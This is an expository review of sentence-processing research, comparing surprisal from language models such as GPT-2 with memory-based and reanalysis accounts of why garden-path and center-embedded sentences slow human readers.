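Paape and colleagues also compared their multi-stage model with one based on surprisal from the small version of GPT-2. They scored each model by the log probability it assigned to held-out data, relative to a baseline that used only the length of the text. The surprisal model improved on the baseline by about 2,190 points and the multi-stage model by about 9,110. Much of the advantage came from long reading times and from readings with backward movements, where a repair process ought to matter most. Adding surprisal to the multi-stage model gained about another 340 points, which suggests that predictability also plays a part.

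The comparison is less one-sided than those numbers suggest. The multi-stage model has a separate parameter for sentences with a temporary ambiguity, so the researchers specify which sentences are hard. A surprisal model has to derive that from the words. The multi-stage model also estimates an 18 to 20% chance of misreading control sentences, which is odd because they were designed not to mislead anyone. Presumably this estimate includes long pauses with other causes. I would trust the broad split between a small, frequent slowdown and a large, occasional one more than any single row of the table. Timkey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from eye movements, arguing that the large slowdown occurs only on readings where the eyes jump back.

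### Measuring the change in structure alone

A multi-stage model estimates the cost of repair from human data, but it can't calculate how much repair a new sentence needs. Alan Zhou, Miloš Stanojević and John Hale propose a way to do this in *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty*. Hale introduced surprisal theory in 2001.

They also assume a reader who assigns probabilities to many structures, but they leave the words out of those structures. Let $Y$ be a tree that records only which positions in the sentence depend on which others. The reader has a distribution $q(Y)$ over these trees before reading a word and $p(Y)$ after reading it. The syntactic belief update is the divergence between them, $D(p \,\|\, q)$. It is zero if the word leaves the distribution unchanged, and positive otherwise.

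For an ideal reader, this quantity is one part of surprisal. Bayes' rule says that after a word $w$ (leaving the earlier words out of the notation),

$$\frac{P(Y \mid w)}{P(Y)} = \frac{P(w \mid Y)}{P(w)}$$

Taking logarithms, averaging over the reader's new beliefs and rearranging gives

$$-\log_2 P(w) = \underbrace{\sum_Y P(Y \mid w)\log_2\frac{P(Y \mid w)}{P(Y)}}_{\text{belief update}} + \underbrace{\sum_Y P(Y \mid w)\log_2\frac{1}{P(w \mid Y)}}_{\text{the word itself}}$$

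Zhou and colleagues credit this decomposition to Jacob Vigly and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehension effort as the cost of inference*. In *The Cost of Information*, a summary of his dissertation, Vigly traces it to work by Levy in 2005.

In the earlier two-structure example, where the word had 9.97 bits of surprisal, the first term is the 4.32 bits of structural change. The second is the other 5.64 bits, the surprisal the word would still have for a reader who already knew the structure. (The parts add up to 9.97 before rounding.)

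The belief update is zero for the word that was equally unlikely under both structures, so the new measure distinguishes two words that surprisal theory treats as equally hard. The second term disappears in Levy's proof because his structures include the words, so each structure determines the next word.

There is some evidence that not all bits are equally costly. Vigly gives the example of somebody who loves "the quaint English langauge". With the probabilities he assumes, the misspelled word has 5 bits of surprisal, but only 2 of them change the reader's beliefs about which word the writer meant. The other 3 concern the spelling. Vigly, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *When unpredictable does not mean difficult to process*, tested such errors with self-paced reading and found that reading times followed the size of the belief update, not surprisal. But their beliefs were about intended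 words, not trees. An unexpected but correctly spelled noun can change beliefs about meaning a lot while barely affecting the tree, so the typing errors support the general principle more than the claim about syntax. (*Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) splits surprisal differently, into shallow and deep processing associated with two brain responses, and keeps the assumption that total effort equals surprisal.)

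Taking something away from surprisal could help explain delays that surprisal underestimates, because researchers can then estimate separately how much each bit of structural change slows reading. In the two-structure example, the garden path differs from its control by 4.32 bits on either measure, but the number of milliseconds per bit changes. Most bits in ordinary text may come from which word appeared, and the usual 2 to 4 ms per bit would then mainly reflect those. A bit of structural change could slow reading more.

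### What the order of the divergence changes

Relative entropy is only one way to measure the distance between two sets of beliefs. Zhou and colleagues use a family of measures called Rényi divergences:

$$D_\alpha(p \,\|\, q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log_2 \sum_Y p(Y)\left(\frac{p(Y)}{q(Y)}\right)^{\alpha - 1}$$

The number $\alpha$ is the order, and as it approaches 1 the formula becomes ordinary relative entropy (KL). Suppose a word moves a reader from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.1, 0.9), leaving a little doubt. The ordinary measure averages the logarithms of the two changes:

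$$0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.1}{0.95} + 0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.9}{0.05} \approx 3.43 \text{ bits}$$

Order 2 averages the ratios first and takes the logarithm afterwards:

$$\log_2\left(\frac{0.1^2}{0.95} + \frac{0.9^2}{0.05}\right) \approx 4.02 \text{ bits}$$

The second structure has become 18 times more probable, and at order 2 that increase dominates the result, hardly offset by the first structure's fall in probability. If the word had ruled out the first structure, every order would give the same 4.32 bits, so the choice of order matters only when the first structure is still possible after the word.

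Zhou and colleagues describe higher orders as putting more weight on the most probable trees, and connect this with theories in which readers keep only a few structures and drop the rest. But a higher order also magnifies small shifts, so that description needs some care. A shift from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.9, 0.1) measures 0.03 bits by the ordinary measure and 0.07 bits at order 2, a larger proportional increase than in the garden-path case.

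### Where the two distributions come from

The divergence only makes sense if both distributions cover the same set of trees, which is hard to ensure while the sentence is still growing. Zhou and colleagues therefore fix the sentence's length in advance and hide the words that the reader hasn't reached. People in Huang and colleagues' experiment could also see how many words were coming, because rows of dashes stood in for them.

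For "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the parser first receives "The old man" followed by three masks, one of them for the full stop. It then receives "The old man the" followed by two masks. Each time, it assigns a probability to every possible tree over the complete sentence. Most of the probability should at first go to trees in which "man" is a noun, then shift to trees in which it is the main verb. The size of that shift is the predicted difficulty of the second "the".

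The trees are dependency trees, in which every word except one is attached to another word, its head. The parser is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a 2019 model that learned by filling in masked words. It gives every possible attachment a score, and a tree's score is the product of the scores of its attachments. To get a tree's probability, its score is divided by the total score of all possible trees. A ten-word sentence has a billion of them, but the total can be calculated from a single determinant, using a theorem from graph theory, without listing the trees. During training, Zhou and colleagues hid everything after a random point in most sentences, so that the parser learned to spread probability over different possible endings. It attached 94% of words correctly in complete sentences, and 78% when the test also included partial ones.

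The parser starts over at each word and never revises an earlier tree, so it measures how much a reader's structure would have to change but does not simulate the repair. The two distributions come from separate calculations, so the split of surprisal is exact for an ideal reader but only approximate for this program.

Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen had also tried to isolate syntax, in 2022, by using the surprisal of a word's grammatical category. Zhou and colleagues object that this measure can predict difficulty where nothing has changed. If a reader gives two categories a probability of one half each before the word, and still does after it, the formula yields one bit. The formula also uses only the current word's category, so it can't represent a later word overturning an earlier decision, as happens in a garden path.

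### Whether this is still prediction

Supporters of surprisal can say that the new measure isn't an alternative to it. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* follows Levy in treating surprisal as already measuring how much beliefs about structure change. Timkey and colleagues distinguish prediction from other processing differently, but they also count belief updates as prediction. They define prediction as updating probabilities over many possible structures, and contrast it with the effort of assembling a structure, or of taking it apart and assembling another.

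Zhou and colleagues reply that their measure is not a function of a word's probability, since the less predictable of two words can cause the smaller update. "The dog chased the table" is much more surprising than "The dog chased the cat", but both sentences have the same tree. I think this answers the first objection well, because their update leaves out the words, which are part of the update that equals surprisal.

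Zhou and colleagues report that their measure puts the three garden paths in the right order of difficulty, though it still underestimates the slowdowns. It doesn't answer Timkey and colleagues' argument, because a reader who shifts probability between trees is still revising expectations, and nothing in the formula corresponds to building a new tree. The two accounts also predict different patterns of reading times. An update of 4 bits is the same size every time someone with those beliefs reads the word, whereas a repair that takes nearly half a second on some occasions and no time on others should produce two distinct groups of reading times.

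## The view that people are limited by memory and models are not

"The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat down" is very hard to understand, though the same words are easy to follow in another order: "The student liked the teacher that called the man that sat down". Warren and Gibson (2002) point out in *The influence of referential processing on sentence complexity* that sentences like the first contain no temporary ambiguity, so the difficulty can't come from repairing a wrong reading. On the memory view, the nested version is hard because the reader meets three people before learning what any of them did, and then has to match each verb to the right person.

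The classic argument for this view is in Miller and Chomsky's *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963). They compare a reader to someone who knows the rules of arithmetic perfectly but can't do many calculations in their head. With pencil and paper, this person can immediately do harder sums without learning new rules, whereas a machine built to do only easy sums would have to be redesigned to do harder ones. People also do better on nested sentences when they have memory aids, which suggests that they know the grammar but lack the memory to apply it.

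Miller and Chomsky support this with a formal result. For a large class of grammars, they describe a procedure that takes a grammar and a number *m* and produces a device with a fixed amount of memory that can correctly analyze any sentence in which phrases of the same type are nested inside each other no more than *m* deep. Analyzing deeper nesting takes more memory but no new rules. A sentence can keep growing at its right edge without requiring more memory. For example, "that the fact that he left was unfortunate is obvious" is hard, while "it is obvious that it was unfortunate that he left" is easy.

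They point out that if memory is finite, some nested sentences must be impossible to understand, but these could be ones with fifty levels. Readers have trouble at two levels, which a memory limit can explain only if memory is also small. They thought the evidence of the time supported nothing more specific than a small memory, so later theories had to work out what readers lose from memory and when.

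### Counting the cost of distance

In 1998 Edward Gibson proposed a theory of how reading uses memory, which he revised in 2000 as the dependency locality theory. It says that readers store incomplete dependencies, such as a subject whose verb has not yet appeared, and link each new word to the earlier words it depends on. The effort of linking, called the integration cost, grows with the distance between the words, because the earlier word fades from memory while the reader processes the words in between, and the reader must reactivate it.

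Warren and Gibson quote the counting rule from the 2000 version: one unit of cost for each new discourse referent between the two words. A discourse referent is a person, thing or event that the text introduces, so in practice the count rises with every new noun phrase and every tensed verb. The verb that the reader is attaching counts as well. Grodner and Gibson (2005), in *Consequences of the Serial Nature of Linguistic Input for Sentenial Complexity*, also charge one unit for introducing a noun. By their method, the driver sentences cost:

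| Subject relative | The | driver | who | followed | the | kids | wondered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

| Object relative | The | driver | who | the | kids | followed | wondered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 + 2 | 3 |

In the object relative, the reader has to make two links at "followed". The link to its subject, "the kids", crosses only "followed" itself, so it scores 1. The link to its object goes back to "who", which stands for the driver, and crosses both "the kids" and "followed", so it scores 2. In the subject relative, "followed" needs only the link to its subject, "who". "Wondered" scores 3 in both sentences, because "the kids", "followed" and "wondered" all come after "driver". The theory therefore predicts that all the extra difficulty of the object relative arises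 at "followed".

The costs are much higher in the double center embedding. The table below leaves out the cost of new nouns. Warren and Gibson get the same numbers for a sentence about a nanny that has the same form.

| Verb | Link to its subject | Link to its object | Total | Total with "you" instead of "the student" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| liked | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| called | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
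| sat | 5 | none | 5 | 4 |

At "called", the reader has to go back past the calling, the liking and the student to find the teacher, who did the calling, which counts as 3. The reader then has to go back past those three and the teacher to find the man, who received the call, which counts as 4. In the easy version of the sentence, each verb comes right after its subject or the "that" standing for it, so each link between a verb and its subject counts as 1. Warren and Gibson assume that how hard a sentence seems overall depends mostly on its hardest point, which here is "called", with a total of 7.

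The last column gives a testable prediction. "You" adds nothing to the count because every text already has a reader. Warren and Gibson asked 40 people to rate the difficulty of 20 double center embeddings, with different kinds of subject in the innermost clause. Sentences with "I" or "you" as that subject were rated easier than those with a description such as "the scientist", a short name such as "Jen", or a "they" that referred to nobody. The last three did not differ reliably. Names as short as the pronouns did not help, so word length probably wasn't the reason, and the result for "they" suggests that a pronoun helps only if the reader knows who it refers to.

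The simple count has problems. In most of their experiments, Warren and Gibson found that difficulty depended more on how accessible a person or thing was to the reader than on a strict division into old and new. The German verbs discussed earlier are harder for the theory to explain, because it predicts that an extra phrase before the verb will slow readers down, not speed them up. *STRUCTURALCOST* (Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues, 2026) reports a large reading experiment in which readers spent less time on the main verb after two embedded clauses than after one. Gibson (2025), in *Syntax*, still argues that longer dependencies are harder to process, and that languages tend to order words in ways that keep them short.

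### When similar nouns compete

An integration cost measures how hard it is to link a word to an earlier one, but it doesn't explain how the reader finds the earlier word. Lewis and Vasishth (2005), in *An Activation-Based Model of Sentence Processing as Skilled Memory Retrieval*, simulate this step with a general theory of human memory. In their model, only a few items are available for immediate use. To attach a verb, the reader retrieves its subject from memory using cues, which are features the subject should have, such as being a singular noun phrase. Another noun with the same features competes with the subject for retrieval.

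How long retrieval takes depends on the activation $A$ of the target noun:

$$A = \ln\Big(\sum_j t_j^{-0.5}\Big) + \sum_k W_k\,(1.5 - \ln n_k) \qquad\qquad T = 0.14\,e^{-A}$$

The first term represents decay, where each $t_j$ is the number of seconds since one of the times the reader stored or retrieved the noun. The second term represents competition, where $n_k$ is the number of items in memory that match cue $k$, and the weights $W_k$ add up to 1. $T$ is the retrieval time in seconds.

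Suppose the reader used a noun just once, one second ago, so the first term is zero. If no other noun matches any of the cues, $A$ is 1.5 and retrieval takes about 31 ms. If a second noun matches all of them, $A$ falls by $\ln 2$, to 0.81, and retrieval takes about 62 ms. Waiting four seconds instead of one would slow retrieval by the same amount as the second noun does, because $4^{-0.5}$ is one half.

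This gives another reason for object relatives to be hard. A reader who reaches "followed" in "The driver who followed" has met only one noun, but in "The driver who the kids followed" the reader has met two by that point, and the driver could also be the one who followed. (The plural "kids" makes the nouns slightly easier to tell apart than two singular nouns would be.) *Semantic and Syntactic Interference in Sentence Comprehension* describes the same competition between a reporter and a senator when the verb is "attacked".

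Double center embeddings are harder because Lewis and Vasishth's model keeps no record of word order. At "liked", the reader can't search for the most recent noun and has to pick out the student by features that the teacher and the man mostly share. Lewis and Vasishth also fitted the model to reading times from five earlier experiments. Predicted and observed times correlated closely, with $R^2$ between 0.76 and 0.91. They adjusted only one parameter, kept it the same across the experiments, and left the other settings at the memory theory's defaults.

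The best-known evidence for competition comes from experiments that Peter Gordon, Randall Hendrick and Marcus Johnson published in 2001. When both nouns were descriptions, as in "The banker that the barber praised", object relatives were harder than subject relatives. Replacing "the barber" with "you" or a name made the difference smaller. *Filling Predictable and Unpredictable Gaps, with and without Similarity-Based Interference* cites later work suggesting that object relatives may be hard to process only when similar nouns interfere.

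It is less clear that the competition happens during retrieval. "You", "the barber" and "the banker" all fit "praised" equally well, so a cue such as "somebody who can praise" doesn't explain why replacing "the barber" with "you" helps. Perhaps two descriptions become hard to tell apart while the reader is storing them. Names helped in Gordon and colleagues' sentences but not in Warren and Gibson's ratings of double embeddings. Grodner and Gibson also question Gordon and colleagues' method, which showed one word at a time in the middle of the screen. Readers spent over 950 ms on each verb in the object relatives, much longer than in normal reading. The two verbs were also next to each other, so difficulty with the first could carry over to the second.

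*Memory Retrieval in Online Sentence Parsing* provides more direct evidence against part of the retrieval model. The model predicts that a similar noun will slow readers down even when the correct noun is available, but the paper's experiments found evidence against such slowdowns. They did find the opposite effect, in which a partly matching noun makes a sentence easier to process. This happens mainly in ungrammatical sentences, where a wrong noun can make an error less noticeable. The model predicts both effects, so finding only one is a problem for it.

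### Joining memory to prediction

The memory view and surprisal theory need not be rivals. Futrell, Gibson and Levy (2020), in *Lossy-Context Surprisal*, suggest that the reader predicts each word from an imperfect memory of the words before it. If $c^*$ is the actual context and $m$ is what the reader remembers of it, the difficulty of a word $w$ is proportional to

$$\sum_m P(m \mid c^*)\,\big[-\log_2 P(w \mid m)\big]$$

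This is the word's surprisal given the memory, averaged over the different ways in which memory might fail. To predict the next word from a damaged memory, the reader has to guess what the context was. Hahn and colleagues (2022), in *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure*, write this as

$$P(w \mid m) = \sum_c P(w \mid c)\,P(c \mid m)$$

where $c$ runs over all the contexts that the reader might have seen.

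In "The keys to the cabinet are", the word "are" might have a probability of 0.2 after "keys" and 0.002 after "key". For a reader with perfect memory, the surprisal at "are" is then 2.3 bits. Another reader remembers only that the second word was "key" or "keys", and gives the singular a probability of 0.7 because it is more common. For this reader, the probability of "are" is 0.7 × 0.002 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.061, which is a surprisal of 4.0 bits. Forgetting one word has added 1.7 bits at the verb. If readers forget it half the time, the average surprisal is about 3.2 bits.

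Forgetting can also make a wrong word easier. Suppose the probabilities for "is" are the other way round, 0.002 after "keys" and 0.2 after "key". The surprisal at "is" is then 9.0 bits for the reader with perfect memory but only 2.8 for the forgetful reader, who finds the ungrammatical verb easier than the correct one. Futrell (2023) writes lossy-context surprisal as ordinary surprisal plus a term for the effect of imperfect memory. As the example shows, that term can be negative for an individual word. This may help explain why readers often don't notice that a double center embedding is missing one of its verbs. *The missing-VP effect in readers of English as a second language* similarly attributes that illusion to both memory limits and the statistics of the language.

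Ordinary surprisal is the special case in which memory is perfect. At the other extreme, *Context Limitations Make Neural Language Models More Human-Like* (2022) notes that a reader who remembers only the last two words makes the same predictions as a model based on three-word sequences. Between these extremes, the theory can accommodate both distance costs and the faster German verbs. Extra words give the reader more information about the coming verb but also more time to forget what came earlier, and either effect could be larger in a given sentence.

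That flexibility is also a weakness, because a researcher who can choose any pattern of forgetting may be able to fit almost any reading times. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that lossy-context surprisal explains difficulty only if its account of memory has some basis other than the reading times. Hahn and colleagues try to meet this requirement. In their model, the chance of remembering a word depends on which word it is and how many words have followed it. They assume that readers have limited memory and use it in the way that makes upcoming words least surprising on average. Readers should then forget common, predictable words, because they can usually guess them.

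*Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions* (2026) tested a prediction of the theory that readers store sentences in memory with errors. "Ever" normally needs a negative word in the right place, so "The authors that no critics recommended have ever" should sound wrong, but many readers accept it. If they have swapped "the" and "no" in memory, they are in effect reading "No authors that the critics recommended have ever", where "ever" is fine. The theory predicts a stronger illusion when the two determiners are more similar, and the experiments confirmed this. In an older explanation, readers store the sentence accurately but then mistakenly retrieve the "no", even though it is in the wrong place. The new result favors the explanation that the stored memory itself is wrong, at least for this illusion.

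### What a transformer can reach

Miller and Chomsky also considered models that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words. Their main objection was that such models would have to be too large. In one of their examples, fourteen words separate the plural subject "people" from its verb "are", so a model would have to look back fifteen words to get the verb right. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are $10^{45}$ possible sequences of fifteen words, far too many to count in any text.

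A transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and most later language models, computes a list of numbers called a key for every word it reads. At a new word, it computes another list called a query, compares it with the keys of all the earlier words, and turns the match scores into attention weights that add up to one. It then combines information from the earlier words according to those weights. Earlier words don't fade or drop out until the text is longer than the model's window, which is 1,024 tokens for GPT-2, so the model has access to every earlier word in the sentences used in these experiments.

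If distance and forgetting cause human difficulty, a model without human memory limits should find object relatives and center embeddings much easier than people do. Nusbaumer and colleagues found some evidence of this. The models they tested partly reproduced the human order of difficulty at the main verb but greatly underestimated the delays. A model's probabilities may still help measure how much memory a sentence demands of people. *Information theoretic storage cost in sentence comprehension* (2026) uses a pre-trained language model to estimate a storage cost for each word, and the estimates reproduce known differences between relative clauses and between center embeddings.

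However, being able to reach a word is not the same as using it correctly. Attention works somewhat like retrieval by cues, and similar words can compete in it too. Suppose the word the model needs has a match score of 5 and ten other words have scores of 0. The weight for a word is $e$ to the power of its score, divided by the total for all the words, so the right word gets about 94% of the attention. If one of the others is a similar noun with a score of 4, the right word's share falls to 70%. Distance has played no part in this. (*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* describes a model that deliberately uses the likeness by restricting a network to a single attention mechanism of this kind, and a later section looks at how well such restrictions work.)

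A transformer has plenty of memory for earlier words, but it has to learn which of them matter, and double center embeddings are rare in its training text. It also has a limited number of layers, so it can do only so many steps of computation before predicting the next word. A model that fails on a nested sentence may therefore fail for a different reason than a person does.

### Rare sentences instead of limited memory

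Object relatives may also be hard because people rarely see them. Grodner and Gibson describe a 2002 version of this idea by Maryellen MacDonald and Morten Christiansen. English sentences usually put the subject before the verb and the object after it. Subject relatives follow this order, while object relatives put the object first. Readers who predict upcoming words from experience should therefore find subject relatives easier, even with unlimited memory.

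The two explanations predict difficulty at different words. On the frequency account, difficulty should begin at "the kids", because a verb is more likely than a new noun phrase after "The driver who". After "the kids", readers know that a verb has to follow, so "followed" should be easy, perhaps even easier than in the subject relative. The integration account predicts difficulty at "followed". A version of the reanalysis view also predicts difficulty at "the kids", because readers first take "who" as the subject of the relative clause and have to change their minds there.

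In 2007, Florencia Reali and Morten Christiansen found a good way to separate frequency from distance. In a large collection of English text, relative clauses with a personal pronoun were more often object relatives, such as "who you followed", than subject relatives, such as "who followed you". People also read these object relatives faster. Dependency locality theory predicts a smaller difference with these pronouns, because "you" adds no difficulty, but not a reversal. "Followed" still requires two links in "The driver who you followed" and one in "The driver who followed you", so the theory assigns it a difficulty of 2 in the first and 1 in the second.

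That is strong evidence that frequency matters, but it doesn't explain why some structures are rarer than others. Grodner and Gibson note that the frequency account leaves this question to theories of how people produce sentences. Miller and Chomsky had already suggested that people don't use deeply nested sentences because such sentences are as hard for the speaker as for the listener. If so, human memory limits have shaped the text that language models learn from. A model with perfect access to every earlier word could then assign low probabilities to structures that people find hard, just because people avoid them.

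## How much of the garden-path slowdown predictability explains

If surprisal explains the whole slowdown in a garden path, a conversion rate from surprisal to reading time, learned from filler sentences, should predict that slowdown. Van Schijndel and Linzen tested this. Later studies have used more readers, other models and finer measures of reading, but have mostly kept the same logic.

### The first tests

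The reading times came from two online experiments, with 224 people for NP/S and NP/Z sentences and 73 for MV/RR. The surprisal values came from two recurrent networks of the same design. One was trained on 80 million words of Wikipedia, where sentences average 27 words. Its surprisal values might understate how unexpected complicated constructions are to an ordinary reader, so van Schijndel and Linzen trained the other on soap-opera dialogue, which averages nine words per sentence.

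Each bit of surprisal that the Wikipedia network assigned to a word in the filler sentences added 1.10 ms to the reading time of the next word, 0.37 ms to the second word after it and 0.39 ms to the third. Six extra bits at the critical word should therefore slow the next word by 6.6 ms and the following two by a little over 2 ms each. The human slowdowns, averaged over the critical word and the two after it, were 15 ms for NP/S, 22 ms for MV/RR and 28 ms for NP/Z. Both networks predicted some slowdown for every construction, but far less than human readers showed.

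The networks' surprisal rose slightly more in NP/S sentences than in NP/Z sentences, but people slowed down almost twice as much on NP/Z sentences. A different conversion rate from surprisal to reading time would not fix this mismatch, because multiplying both predictions by the same number can't reverse their order.

Van Schijndel and Linzen also checked whether the networks were too crude for the test. By their rough calculation, explaining the NP/Z slowdown would require about 18 bits of surprisal at the critical word, 14 more than in the control. The networks could produce values that high, since they gave some filler words more than 18 bits. The Wikipedia network also favored the same wrong structures as people. After an opening like "When Mary visited the doctor", it expected a prepositional phrase or a comma, but in the control sentences it correctly expected a verb.

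In NP/S and MV/RR sentences, the networks' predictions rose and fell across the three words roughly as people's reading times did. In NP/Z sentences, both networks predicted that people would read the critical word slightly faster in the garden path than in the control, but people read it more slowly.

One possible reason for the shortfall is that unexpected structure slows people more than equally unexpected vocabulary, because people read to understand, while a network learns only to predict words. In *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty*, Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen (2022) tested this by training recurrent networks to predict both the next word and its supertag, a detailed grammatical category that records what the word combines with. "Gathered" has one supertag in "The squirrels gathered near the tree" and another in "The squirrels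 gathered a few acorns", where it takes an object.

Supertag surprisal helps distinguish two ways a word can be unexpected. In "the newfound microbes were", "microbes" is a rare word in an ordinary position, so the word has high surprisal but its supertag has low surprisal. "Trying" is a common word, but in "girls trying to save up" it starts a reduced relative clause, so the word and its supertag both have high surprisal. Arehalli and colleagues used the filler sentences to learn a separate conversion rate for each kind of surprisal. This increased the predicted garden-path slowdowns, but people's actual slowdowns were still about ten times as large.

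### Two thousand readers

These early experiments had too few readers to establish how the three constructions rank, let alone how individual sentences do. Huang and colleagues designed their 2,000-person study to fix this. Arehalli and colleagues had used an early version of its data. Every participant read all three constructions, and between 220 and 440 people read each sentence. The garden-path sentences came in sets of three, one per construction, with the same critical word and the same two words after it, so differences between constructions could not come from those words.

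Huang and colleagues calculated surprisal with a recurrent network trained on Wikipedia and with the smallest GPT-2. For MV/RR sentences, the two models predicted slowdowns of 6.6 and 7.1 ms on the word after the critical word, where people slowed down by 202 ms. For NP/S sentences, the human slowdown was about ten times the prediction. With GPT-2, each bit of surprisal at one word added 1.12 ms to the reading time of the next, so a slowdown of 202 ms would require about 180 extra bits.

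The models also predicted about the same slowdown for all three constructions, with overlapping margins of error, whereas the human slowdown was more than three times as large for MV/RR as for NP/S.

Some garden-path sentences are consistently harder than others of the same type. When Huang and colleagues split their readers into two random halves, the halves largely agreed on which sentences of a given type were hardest, with reliabilities of 0.81 to 0.84. Surprisal accounted for about half of the explainable variation among NP/S sentences and less among the other two types. The variation was also not fully explained by how plausible the wrong reading is (would a girl attack a lamb?) or by how often the verb appears in the pattern that the sentence turns out to need. Why sentences of the same type differ so much is still largely unknown.

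A few very long reading times can inflate an average, so Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis with the logarithms of the reading times. This roughly halved the human slowdowns. Across all the constructions and both models, the human slowdown was still 3 to 27 times what the models predicted, compared with 5 to 31 times in the original analysis. The gap therefore appears with either method, though its size depends on which is used.

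The reanalysis view also has trouble explaining the slowdown for a grammatical error ("the doctors stops working"), which was about seven times as large as predicted. An ungrammatical sentence has no correct structure for the reader to find, so the extra time can't come from building one. It might come from noticing that something is wrong, or from looking for a repair that doesn't exist. Some of the unexplained time in garden paths could have the same source.

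The results on filler sentences are a reason for caution about surprisal's success on ordinary text. Predictions of reading times for the filler words were good, but they were almost as good without surprisal, because word length and frequency accounted for most of the accuracy. Garden-path sentences and their controls share the same critical words, so length and frequency can't help predict the difference in reading times between them.

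### Readings where the eyes move on and readings where they go back

Eye movements can show whether the long delays occur only some of the times people read a sentence, as repair theories predict. Timkey and colleagues recorded 368 people's eye movements as they read Huang and colleagues' sentences. They compared the results with 409 sets of surprisal values from models including recurrent networks, GPT-2, Pythia, networks that build explicit trees, and models that forget some of the earlier words.

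Timkey and colleagues sorted the readings by whether the eyes moved forward or backward after first leaving a word. When the eyes moved forward, the researchers measured the time spent on the word. When the eyes moved backward, they measured both the time on the word before the jump and the total time until the eyes got past the word, including rereading. They also measured how often the eyes moved backward. They estimated a separate conversion rate from the fillers for each measure, so a model with a low rate for one measure could still do well on another.

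The table shows the difference between garden paths and controls, averaged over the three constructions. The brackets give the 95% intervals for people.

| Measure | Word | People | Closest model prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time on the word when the eyes then go forward | Critical word | 17 ms (6 to 27) | 12 ms |
| | Next word | 16 ms (6 to 26) | 12 ms |
| Increase in backward eye movements | Critical word | 92% (69 to 118) | 8% |
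| | Next word | 102% (79 to 126) | 21% |
| Time until the eyes get past the word, after going back | Critical word | 313 ms (218 to 406) | 29 ms |
| | Next word | 584 ms (441 to 712) | 29 ms |

When readers' eyes moved on, surprisal from GPT-2 predicted a slowdown of 12 ms, which is well inside the human range at both words. A statistical comparison also favored the hypothesis that surprisal accounts for the full slowdown in these readings.

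Every model greatly underpredicted how much garden paths increase looking back and rereading. The percentages in the table are relative increases. If readers looked back from 10% of critical words in the controls, a 92% increase would bring that to about 19%, while an 8% increase would bring it to 10.8%. Readers also spent 51 ms longer on a word before jumping back from it, but the models predicted at most 6 ms. The gap was largest for rereading time, where the human effect at the word after the critical one was 20 times the largest prediction. Three of the model families predicted less rereading time at that word in garden paths than in controls.

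The models often predicted a larger slowdown for forward reading than for rereading, the opposite of what people showed. This suggests that the pattern does not arise merely because small effects are easier to match than large ones. In the filler sentences, surprisal was more closely related to forward reading than to the other measures. People apparently look back in easy sentences for reasons that have little to do with predictability, such as overshooting a word.

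The one exception in forward reading was the word after the critical word in MV/RR sentences, where people slowed down by 33 ms (19 to 48) and GPT-2 predicted 11 ms. MV/RR is the hardest of the three constructions, so some readers may have repaired the sentence there without looking back. Paape and colleagues' model allows for such covert repair and often places it one region late. At their estimate of somewhat under half a second per repair, covert repair on only about one forward reading in twenty would account for the 22 ms beyond GPT-2's prediction. This explanation is a guess, but it shows how readers can reanalyze a sentence even when their eyes move forward.

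Timkey and colleagues conclude that surprisal captures the routine part of reading a garden-path sentence, and that the large delays occur only when that routine fails. They leave open whether surprisal reflects only how long it takes to recognize a word, or also how long it takes to fit the word into the sentence when this goes smoothly.

The close match in forward readings should be treated with some caution, because those readings are not a random sample. They may be the occasions on which a reader was already leaning toward the right structure, whereas GPT-2 gives a word the same surprisal for every reader. Part of the agreement could therefore be coincidence. But this problem doesn't make surprisal a full explanation, because Timkey and colleagues generally reached the same conclusions with the usual eye-tracking measures, which combine both kinds of reading.

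Brain recordings offer some independent support for the split. Timkey and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Metzner and colleagues that recorded eye movements and electrical brain activity at the same time. Odd words at the end of a sentence always produced the N400, a brain response that depends on how predictable a word is. When readers looked back, these words also produced a large P600, a later response that researchers have linked to detecting errors and to difficulty fitting a word into its context.

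### Whether more surprisal could close the gap

The models may simply give critical words too much probability. Timkey and colleagues calculated how large this error would have to be to explain the slowdown, making each assumption as favorable to surprisal as they could.

They started with the conversion rate for time spent after going back, including rereading. They took the model with the highest rate and then used the top of its margin of error, 12.4 ms per bit. For the human effect, they used the bottom of the range at the word after the critical one, 419 ms. (The interval they report elsewhere starts at 441 ms, which would make the gap slightly larger.) The extra surprisal needed is

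$$\frac{419 \text{ ms}}{12.4 \text{ ms per bit}} \approx 34 \text{ bits}$$

A difference of 34 bits means that the critical word is about 17 billion times less likely in the garden path than in the control. The highest surprisal this model gave any word in the experimental sentences was 25 bits. Even if a critical word had a surprisal of 25 bits in the garden path and was completely certain in the control (0 bits), the predicted effect would be only 25 × 12.4 = 310 ms. Matching the average human effect of 584 ms, instead of the bottom of the range, would take a difference of 47 bits.

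Raising the surprisal of critical words would also worsen the predictions that already work. The largest predicted rereading effect is a twentieth of the human one. If the extra surprisal at critical words were 20 times as large, GPT-2's prediction for forward readings would rise from 12 ms to about 240 ms, but people slow down by only 17 ms in those readings. A single set of probabilities can't easily fit both forward readings and rereading, at least if each bit of surprisal always adds the same amount of reading time.

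That last condition suggests another reply. Some researchers think that each additional bit of surprisal slows readers more than the one before, so that the step from 15 to 16 bits adds more reading time than the step from 5 to 6. Most words in ordinary text have low surprisal, so a straight line fitted to them would then underpredict the slowdown at a very surprising word.

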